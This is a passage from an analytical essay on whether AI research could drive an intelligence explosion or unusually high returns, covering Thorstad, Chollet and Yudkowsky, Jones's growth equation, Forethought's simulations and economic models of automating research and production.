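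One response to Thorstad is to count researchers instead of measuring intelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined. Doubling efficiency then doubles the workforce, even if no individual system becomes cleverer. When a reader objected online that identical copies don't add up the way different people do, Kirk-Giannini asked him to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and think of new ones, while a company hiring ordinary engineers has to choose from an ever weaker pool. The reader agreed that a couple of extra Avas would add roughly proportionate output, but expected a whole company of them to share her blind spots.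 Thorstad still has an objection, though a narrower one, because an explosion would need the millionth copy to be worth nearly as much as the second.

Thorstad's two remaining reasons, bottlenecks and physical limits, count against the assumption that research will have enough of everything else it needs. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, making the rest instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. New chip factories cost billions, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He accepts that AI might speed up mining, construction and energy supply, but not that it could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight.

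These are strong objections to a thousandfold improvement within months, but weaker ones to a high return on effort, because even a tenfold limit would allow a tenfold speed-up. The physical limits also apply mainly to hardware. For software, Thorstad argues only that progress must slow if algorithms are already close to the best possible. He grants that there is "doubtless room for improvement" but says it is unclear how much.

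Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they think is supported by much better arguments. In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad accused people who add the word "weak" of trying to "backpedal". As he describes it, the weak version is only the claim that AI will improve until it reaches general intelligence, not necessarily at an accelerating rate. He called this "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion".

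Thorstad has a point if people defend the weak claim and then go on asserting the strong one. But his paper sets aside a range of weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. The leverage argument belongs with these, since it can succeed even if self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed amount. His case makes a sustained intelligence explosion look poorly supported, but it does much less to show that a year's work on AI yields no more than a year's work on something else.

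### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Nine days later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet argues that a better brain achieves little without better surroundings. A human brain placed in an octopus might never learn to use its new limbs, and children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak. He compares improving the brain alone to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. He points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. If he is right, effort spent on AI systems alone would soon stop producing gains, because their surroundings would limit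 them.

He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that we don't face all possible problems. For example, a rule for predicting a biased coin might always give heads a 73 per cent chance, which works perfectly for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession doesn't assume a particular bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It soon predicts the 73 per cent coin nearly as well as the first rule does, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, and can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out one mind being much better than another at the problems that come up.

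Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. It needed experience, as Chollet says any mind does, but three days' worth was enough, which shows that dependence on surroundings need not make progress slow. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because the rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games at almost no cost. An AI can find out whether a new way of training works only by running the training. Chollet's argument still holds wherever experience is slow or expensive to get, as it is in much of AI research.

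The argument from high IQs is weaker. Human brains are all roughly the same size and design, so differences among people are weak evidence about a mind that is far larger or faster. Yudkowsky notes that even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build rockets, but that would have been a poor reason to expect that humans never could.

Chollet goes further and claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, and that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times faster would speed it up by at most a factor of 5. These are only guesses, and in the first he concedes that 95 per cent of the extra thinking speed would be wasted. But a factor of 50 would still be an enormous return, and it is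 hard to see how Chollet could argue that the factor is only 1.

### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet also argues that self-improving systems are already common and don't improve explosively. Manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and invested money earns more money to invest. His main example is science, where each discovery helps with later ones and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet he thinks physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

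Yudkowsky calls the general claim "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale", because the economy is full of such loops and has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees about recent science but blames bureaucracy and the difficulty of combining human minds. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people playing together online in a single game of chess. But a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, whereas scientists can work on thousands of separate problems, so people probably combine better in science than the game suggests. Chollet's measure of progress is only an impression, but if it is roughly right, it is serious evidence that discoveries get harder very quickly.

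Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, uses a simulation to argue that research gets exponentially harder. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, whose impact and required effort are random numbers between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet applies the same rule to an AI that studies AI. Each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth a fixed fraction less than the last, so its progress slows and its total knowledge approaches a limit.

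However, the three figures don't fall exponentially, since the second researcher achieves 61 per cent less than the first but the third achieves only 21 per cent less than the second. The figures fit much better if total impact K grows with the square root of total effort E. For random impacts and effort requirements like Chollet's, the mathematics predicts roughly this growth until a third of all the effort in the pool has been used.

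Under the square-root rule, doubling the total impact, K, takes four times the effort, and each extra unit of effort adds an amount proportional to 1/K. But if a self-improving AI works at a speed proportional to K, the two effects cancel and K rises at a constant rate without extra resources from outside. Progress fades only as the pool runs low, and Chollet accepts that new ideas can enlarge the pool. On this reckoning, his simulation supports steady progress, which is far from both explosion and stagnation.

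Chollet makes an exception for an AI whose resources grew exponentially, which could keep up steady progress, or do better if they grew fast enough. AI research may differ from physics here, because a discovery in AI may allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, while a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, so society had to train them. Science could then be a poor guide to AI even if Chollet has described science correctly.

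Chollet's later remarks are mostly about what current AI can do. Simon Willison, a software developer, records two of them on his blog. In May 2024 Chollet wrote that using language models to generate a hundred times as many low-quality papers would slow science down. In January 2025 he wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1, a simple test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to adapt beyond memorised skill. In Mindscape's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, he holds that language models will never be truly intelligent but that other kinds of AI might be. In the 2017 essay he denied that general intelligence exists, yet he now lists developing it among his main interests and has co-founded a company called Ndea.

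In an undated clip from AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and agrees that any problem-solving process can be accelerated. He still expects no explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This is more modest than his claim that human brains never held AI back, and it leaves open how much progress speeds up before the next bottleneck limits it.

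## When feedback outruns diminishing returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accepted that discoveries get harder to find, but argued that AI systems doing AI research might improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden then estimated how fast and how far this improvement would go. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published both papers.

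On this view, how much leverage AI work has depends on a few numbers, and comparisons with evolution, chess or the history of physics can't settle it. The same equation can give a fizzle or an explosion, depending on the values of those numbers.

### From Jones's equation to r

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain economic growth. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Then

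rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that stands for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. When a laboratory doubles its staff, some of the new researchers pursue the same ideas as existing staff or wait for their results. Doubling the staff doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, if λ is 0.6.

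The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ / A^β. With a fixed staff, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β, so the rate halves if β = 1 and falls by 16 per cent if β = 0.25. If β is above zero, a fixed group of human researchers makes progress at a falling percentage rate, as in Thorstad's fishing pond analogy.

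Now let AI do the research. A stock of chips, C, can run a certain number of AI researchers, and if the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many. So L = C × A, and the equation becomes

rate of increase of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Yudkowsky's equation for a self-improving mind had the same form, with a single unexplained exponent p. Here the exponent has two parts that economists know how to study. Each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, while rising difficulty divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same condition for a fixed stock of chips.

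The ratio r can be estimated without knowing λ and β separately, using data from years in which people did all the research. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional model. If algorithms improved faster than research inputs grew, the loop should accelerate once better algorithms supply the researchers. This assumes that a million AI researchers working in parallel would face difficulties no worse than the past growth of human teams suggests. As the article's title indicates, limits on parallel work are one reason to doubt that.

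Like Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's reply to Thorstad, this model counts researchers instead of measuring intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". It treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also try to make themselves more intelligent whenever that would help more. But the model is a lower bound only if its other assumptions hold, including that the chips can run enough experiments for all those researchers and that each gain can be used for further research immediately.

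### What a small change in r does

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is the same as 2^(λ(1/r − 1)).

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | 24.6 years |
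| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 6.3 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings take only 110 months, and the equation reaches infinity at that point. The equation can still describe the years before a real system reaches some limit well.

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling takes about 14 months in the slowest case and 11 in the fastest, and a single lucky discovery could easily hide that difference. By the tenth doubling, when efficiency has risen about a thousandfold, the slowest case has taken four times as long as the fastest.

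The gap also depends on λ, which determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down for a given r. If λ is 0.3, each doubling takes 1.05 times as long as the last at r = 0.8 and 0.97 times as long at r = 1.2. Ten doublings then take 12.8 years and 8.6 years, respectively. When λ is low because extra researchers mostly get in each other's way, being just above or just below the threshold makes surprisingly little difference to how long the first thousandfold gain takes.

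### Large returns without acceleration

Even below the threshold, feedback raises the return on any input a laboratory gets from outside. Suppose the stock of chips grows by 2 per cent a year and r is 0.5. If people did the research and their effort also grew by 2 per cent a year, efficiency would grow by 1 per cent a year. If AI does the research, effort grows with both efficiency and the number of chips. Efficiency growth then settles at 2 per cent a year, because effort grows by 4 per cent (2 from chips and 2 from efficiency) and half of 4 is 2.

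To get the general rule, call the growth of the outside input x and the growth of efficiency g. With feedback, g = r(x + g), which gives g = rx/(1 − r). Without feedback it would be rx. The loop therefore multiplies the long-run growth by 1/(1 − r). If AI does only part of the research, loop strength takes the place of r, and the multiplier is

1/(1 − loop strength)

Feedback multiplies an initial improvement by 1/(1 − r), where r is the loop strength. The multiplier is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so a small error in r changes the result greatly when r is near 1. The same formula gives the number of neutrons in Fermi's pile below the critical point.

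These multipliers apply to growth rates, so their effects can be larger than they sound. If a laboratory's chips triple every year, feedback at a loop strength of 0.5 raises its yearly gain in efficiency from 1.7-fold to threefold. At 0.9, which is still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, feedback raises the gain from 2.7-fold to almost 20,000-fold. Something else, such as the time it takes to train a model, would surely limit the laboratory first.

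Efficiency growth also takes time to reach the full multiple. Suppose AI takes over at the pace people had reached, with r = 0.9 and λ = 1. Efficiency growth then takes 110 years to reach half its final rate if chip capacity grows by 2 per cent a year, but two years if capacity triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the wait would currently be short.

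They also make a rough estimate of the loop strength today, by multiplying three elasticities:

- Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return to research at 1.
- They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their scale, the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is about 6.5.
- The elasticity of research effort with respect to capability is the one they know least about. The loop would reach the threshold if each extra point on the index raised research effort by about 15 per cent.

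Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025, this comes to about 9 per cent a point. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6, and the multiplier is about 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would mean a weaker loop. They also think each point now adds more than it used to, so an average over the whole period may understate the effect of the latest models. A multiplier around 2 would be far from an explosion but still a very good return, provided the same people and chips could not have achieved as much elsewhere.

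### Fast progress and strong feedback

A laboratory can make rapid progress without feedback by buying chips and hiring people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) therefore measures feedback separately from speed, using a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number equals χa/σ, where a is how much a gain in the AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

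As a made-up example, let a be 1.5 and σ be 1. If 60 per cent of the potential gain survives, the reproduction number is 0.9. If the laboratory checks and adopts good ideas more efficiently, so that 80 per cent survives, the number rises to 1.2 and the laboratory crosses the threshold with the same AI system. In the simplest version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't change the reproduction number, because discoveries come faster but the easy ones also run out faster.

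For the same reason, rapidly rising test scores are poor evidence of strong feedback. A well-funded laboratory can improve quickly below the threshold, and one that has just crossed it may improve at an ordinary pace for a while. Burtsev argues that telling them apart would require measuring the feedback and the rising difficulty over several development cycles.

The value of a single extra improvement depends on the same balance. In Jones's equation, with a fixed stock of chips and AI doing all the research, an extra improvement that would have taken the AI a month to find makes everything afterwards arrive a month earlier. This is true whatever r is, but r determines whether that month's lead becomes worth more or less over time. In the example with λ = 1, the lead is worth about 6 per cent more efficiency at the start. At r = 1.2, the pace of improvement doubles after six doublings of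 efficiency, and the lead is then worth 12 per cent. At r = 0.8, the pace halves after four doublings, and the lead is then worth 3 per cent.

Improvements also spread between laboratories. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory's reproduction number is below 1 on its own. But if both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next cycle, so together they are above the threshold. Burtsev shows that the same holds for any number of laboratories if enough of their gains spread. A company that counts only its own gains would therefore underestimate the return on its work, just as the productivity of Engelbart's team was a poor guide to the value of the mouse.

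The reproduction number may not stay above the threshold of 1. In Burtsev's model, research within a given approach gets harder without limit as the approach nears its best possible performance, so the number eventually falls back below 1. A new kind of architecture could raise it again.

### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation at the point where AI can do all the research at an AI company. For illustration, they replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the person and think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. They assume that the company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on, and that nobody slows the work down to check that it is safe or legal, or to understand what the AI has found.

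Their equation adds experiment compute to Jones's, because researchers need to test their ideas. Effective research input becomes labour^α × compute^(1−α). With α = 0.5, ten times as much labour raises research input only about threefold if experiment compute stays the same. The condition for acceleration also changes, because r becomes αλ/β. Their median values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 would give r = 2.4 if labour were the only input, but the need for experiments cuts this to 1.2. Under the formula, extra labour can still make up for any shortage of compute, which critics dispute.

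The same equation gives the jump in speed when the AI researchers first start work. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. Estimates from surveys of human AI researchers range from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a more cautious median of 8, partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

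They then run the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range:

| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 | Small surveys of AI researchers and the formula above |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Data on image recognition, then several adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 to 16 | 11 | Comparisons with human learning and a good deal of guesswork |
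| αλ, the elasticity of research speed with respect to labour | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Assumption |

In about 60 per cent of the runs, AI makes more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year. In about 20 per cent, it makes more than ten years of progress in that time. Because the company's chips are fixed and Davidson and Houlden assume that software has accounted for only half of recent progress, software has to make six years of progress in a year to produce three years of overall progress.

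The 60 per cent differs from the chance that feedback beats diminishing returns, as putting all four medians into the formula shows. An eightfold speed-up that lasted a year would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. Feedback adds little to this, because Davidson and Houlden make r fall steadily as software approaches its limits. From a starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1 after seven or eight doublings. By then the pace has risen by only another 16 per cent or so, and afterwards it falls. The year ends with a little over three years of overall progress, slightly less than the four years that a constant eightfold pace would have given.

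The large return in this typical case therefore comes almost entirely from having 900 times as much labour, not from acceleration, so it depends less on r than the debate about explosions suggests. It depends more on the initial speed-up, which nobody has yet been able to observe. Acceleration matters much more for the extreme outcomes. To fit ten years of progress into one, r has to stay high for a long time and the limits have to be far away.

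### How much of this is judgement

The estimate for r has the most data behind it, but those data come from a different kind of AI and from years when people did the research and chips became more plentiful. Davidson and Houlden adjust the estimate upwards because better models are more capable as well as cheaper to run, and downwards because the number of chips in their scenario is fixed. They then allow for an error of a factor of three either side of 1.2, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The probability of acceleration depends largely on that central estimate. With every proportional change in r equally likely within the range, 58 per cent of the probability lies above 1. If they had applied the same factor of three to a central estimate of 0.8, only about 40 per cent would.

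Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence about λ. One of the surveys behind the initial speed-up had five respondents, whose estimates of the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times. The starting pace also involves judgement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this doubling time to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because a more capable model is worth more than a larger number of copies.

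The limits of software are the most speculative input to the simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In the paper's online discussion, one author agreed that the real uncertainty about these limits is far greater than the simulation allows. A wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely, and presumably very modest ones too.

Two variants of the model show how much such choices matter. In one, the company has to retrain its models from scratch and uses some of its software gains to shorten the training runs, which hardly changes the results. In the other, AI takes over the research gradually over five years. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is still close to 60 per cent, but the chance of fitting in ten years rises to 32 per cent, probably because this version starts with a higher r and software further from its limits.

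Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact figures. Their 60 per cent depends on their beliefs about the inputs, and someone with different beliefs could get a very different answer from the same equation. Other people who work on AI seem more cautious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance to explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence. The survey asked about a different outcome, so its figure can't be compared directly with Forethought's.

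### When the chips improve too

Assuming a fixed stock of chips simplifies the mathematics, but a company with very capable AI would probably also use it to get more and better chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider three separate loops. In the first, AI improves the software; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. They ask how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress on its own.

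They put the odds at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The software odds are close to even because they estimate that r for software is close to 1. They think r is comfortably higher for chip design, even after allowing for some experts' belief that current technology is approaching its physical limits.

The argument for chip production is different because it hardly depends on research. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of about 1. If the robots also improve at all, r rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but in the past people have more than made up for such shortages by finding better methods and substitutes.

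The loops can also reinforce one another, because their r values add up if the company improves both its software and its chips. A software loop at 0.7 and a chip-design loop at 0.5 would together reach 1.2. Davidson and colleagues therefore raise the odds to about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and to 90 per cent for all three loops. Both estimates would be higher if the loops were independent. For all three, the chance that at least one sustained acceleration would then be 1 − (0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2), or 96.5 per cent, even before adding any r values. But the loops are likely to fail together. For example, all of them become weaker if greater intelligence turns out to be of little use in research.

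These odds leave out regulation and any decision to slow down. Davidson and colleagues describe their work as a rough research note, and their reasons support the order of the three figures better than the exact values. For example, it is hard to say why chip technology deserves 65 per cent rather than 55 or 75.

The odds also don't measure speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger loops through the economy to be slower than those inside AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how the two kinds combine. Someone who can reinvest gains quickly might get more from a software loop at 0.9 than from a factory loop at 1.1, at least for the first few years. The factory loop also depends least on AI laboratories, because most of the work in it is making robots, machinery and buildings.

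## Why effort might pay more in the wider economy

A company with a capable AI system can use it to design the next one. It can also use the system to answer customers, keep accounts and, with robots, run factories. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that this ordinary work would create more value. They accept, though, that an AI system used only for research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth.

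They aren't sceptical about AI itself. In the comments on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, one of them expects AI to equal or surpass people in virtually every domain eventually. An earlier review that Erdil co-wrote, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), examines whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. One of its main arguments that this could happen is that an economy can't use spare money to manufacture more people, but it could buy more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more.

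### What research contributes to growth

Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, or about 20 per cent of the growth, to R&D, half of it private and half public. About half the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing ideas, which fits Hanson's point that small insights from many people matter a great deal.

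They also compare the effects of adding labour and R&D. One per cent more labour raises US output by about 0.6 per cent, while 1 per cent more R&D raises it by perhaps a fifth as much, or 0.12 per cent. They conclude that ordinary labour is the best target for automation because the economy spends the most on it.

This is a good argument about the total value of AI, but a weaker one about the return on each unit of effort. By their own figures, the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Adding 1 per cent to all labour therefore costs 20 times as much as adding 1 per cent to research labour but achieves only five times as much, so a dollar spent on researchers returns about four times as much as a dollar spent on workers in general. The true ratio is probably lower, because some of the 0.12 per cent comes from laboratories and equipment, but it would have to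 fall by three quarters before ordinary work returned as much as research. If there were only enough chips for a few thousand AI workers, it would make sense to start with research.

The 20 per cent may also be too low. A more productive economy can afford more equipment, so some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett credit to capital would not have happened without research. In the standard growth model, if capital earns a third of all income, each percentage point that research adds directly to productivity eventually adds 1.5 points to output. R&D's contribution would then rise from 0.4 points to 0.6, nearly a third of total growth.

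However, much of the benefit of research goes to companies that didn't pay for it. A developer can charge customers for an AI accountant, but competitors may copy what its AI researchers discover. This is one reason Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn most of their revenue from ordinary work. They could be right even if research does more good per dollar.

### Which jobs AI takes over first

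If a scientist's job were mostly reasoning, AI might automate science first and everything else afterwards. Erdil and Barnett checked how much of a medical scientist's job is reasoning, using 14 tasks from a US survey of occupations. They judged that six of the tasks needed only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The other eight included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found a similar pattern. They argue that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

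But AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so the need for hands-on work hardly applies to them. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) also cite a study which found that, of 11 groups of jobs, scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. This finding doesn't directly contradict Erdil and Barnett, because a model can help with much of a job long before it can do all of it.

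So far, AI seems to have taken over more of the work in AI development than in ordinary business. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's new code. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. But writing most of the code is far from doing all the research, so AI could still take over many ordinary jobs completely before it takes over research.

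### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek compare what happens in economic models when AI takes over production, research or both. They find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

Today, machines need people to run them, so a country that doubles its machines but not its workers gets much less than twice the output. Once machines can do the workers' jobs too, output can grow in proportion to the number of machines. If each machine can build half of another machine in a year, the number of machines grows by 50 per cent a year as long as the economy reinvests everything, even if nobody invents anything. As with the robot factories described earlier, better technology also raises the growth rate.

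Scarce natural resources would limit this, though perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek suppose that land and other resources earn 5 per cent of all income, and that automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 per cent. In their model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by one minus capital's share. This formula has the same form as the multiplier 1/(1 − loop strength), where the loop is machines building machines. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, automation raises economic growth from 1.5 per cent (1/0.67) to 20 per cent (1/0.05).

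Automating research while people still do the production has a much smaller long-run effect in the same framework. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r is only about a third for the whole economy. At that value, long-run growth in output per person depends on population growth, and automating research raises it from a third of the population growth rate to a half. If the population grows at 1 per cent a year, growth in output per person rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

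Before that long run, though, the economy could go through a research boom. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has now. They might work out how to automate production as well. If they brought the jump from 1.5 to 20 per cent growth forward by one year, output in every later year would be about 18 per cent higher than otherwise (1.20/1.015 = 1.18). That would be a very large return on research, even though nearly all the extra output would come from ordinary production.

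Research alone could also do much better if it focused on the right industries. Trammell and Korinek give an r of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming the industry got no help from progress elsewhere, and above 1 for software. But they warn that further progress may require information that only real economic activity produces, such as data on what people learn on the job. In that case, even millions of brilliant AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce that information.

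### Progress that stays inside AI research

A shortage of such data could also let the narrow capabilities that help AI research improve much faster than the broad ones that raise economic output. Cunningham and colleagues assume that only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the loop can speed up even if the broad ones don't improve.

In their model, progress in broad capabilities speeds up only if growth in algorithmic efficiency speeds up faster than its effect on those capabilities fades. To use invented numbers, each doubling of efficiency might make efficiency grow 15 per cent faster but make further gains 20 per cent less useful for broad capabilities, because the data for practical work are running out. After each doubling, broad capabilities would then improve at 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92 times their previous rate, so AI research would speed up while progress in the rest of the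 economy slowed down.

The boundary between the two kinds of capability would be less sharp in practice. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress where a computer can easily check the results, which includes much mathematics and programming as well as AI research. AI might then solve old mathematical problems while making little difference to messier work. They consider this uneven acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

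Leverage could then look high to an AI developer and low to everyone else. Suppose one unit of effort eventually produces ten units of algorithmic improvement, but each unit of improvement gives people only 0.05 units of benefit. The effort returns 0.5 units of benefit, less than an activity with no feedback that returns one unit of benefit per unit of effort.

Narrow progress might later prove useful more widely. A system built to optimise algorithms could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would make the shortage of data much less important. The value of that chance is hard to estimate, but it is a good reason not to judge work on algorithms only by its immediate uses.

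There is little direct evidence of how strongly the economy responds to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe the measured contribution to economic output as small compared with what the systems can do. But some of the benefit may not show up in companies' accounts. They cite a study in which people were asked how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The study estimated that the benefit to users is substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

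### Adding research and the economy together

Research and ordinary work do not fully compete, because each can fund or improve the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models two kinds of feedback, which they explain in plain language in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. One is technological, as when better software helps researchers design better chips. The other is economic, as when AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

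Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In everyday terms, each dollar that the economy spends on running AI eventually has to bring in more than a dollar of output. In the simplest version of the model, three things determine whether this happens:

- labour's share of income before automation;
- how quickly research gets harder in areas such as algorithms and chips;
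- the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector.

Cunningham and colleagues also add the loops together in their own model with economic feedback, and the combined effect can be much larger than that of either loop alone. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, close to their rough upper estimate for today, it multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. An economic loop of 0.3, an invented figure, would multiply it by about 1.4. Together, the two loops have a strength of 0.9 and multiply growth by 10. Adding 0.1 to either loop would bring the total to the threshold of 1, so effort achieves more in whichever loop is easier to strengthen.

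A single company can run the economic loop by selling AI services and using the revenue to buy more chips, though AI companies still get most of their money from investors. The loop doesn't work if AI becomes good only at narrow tasks with little economic value. Automating ordinary work can therefore also speed up AI research, a second benefit that Erdil and Barnett's comparison of current spending leaves out.

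Davidson and colleagues calculate that long-run growth would double if AI took over 8 per cent of tasks in every sector, and would become explosive at 13 per cent. The last few percentage points have a much larger effect than the first few for the same reason that Fermi's pile became so sensitive as k approached 1.

They also find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. Chip research is a tiny part of the economy, so automating 1 per cent of it should take far less work than automating 1 per cent of all production, and the difference per unit of effort could be much larger than tenfold. Within the model, this strongly supports high leverage. However, the finding concerns chips more than the algorithms that AI laboratories mostly work on, and it measures progress towards explosive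 growth rather than direct benefit to people.

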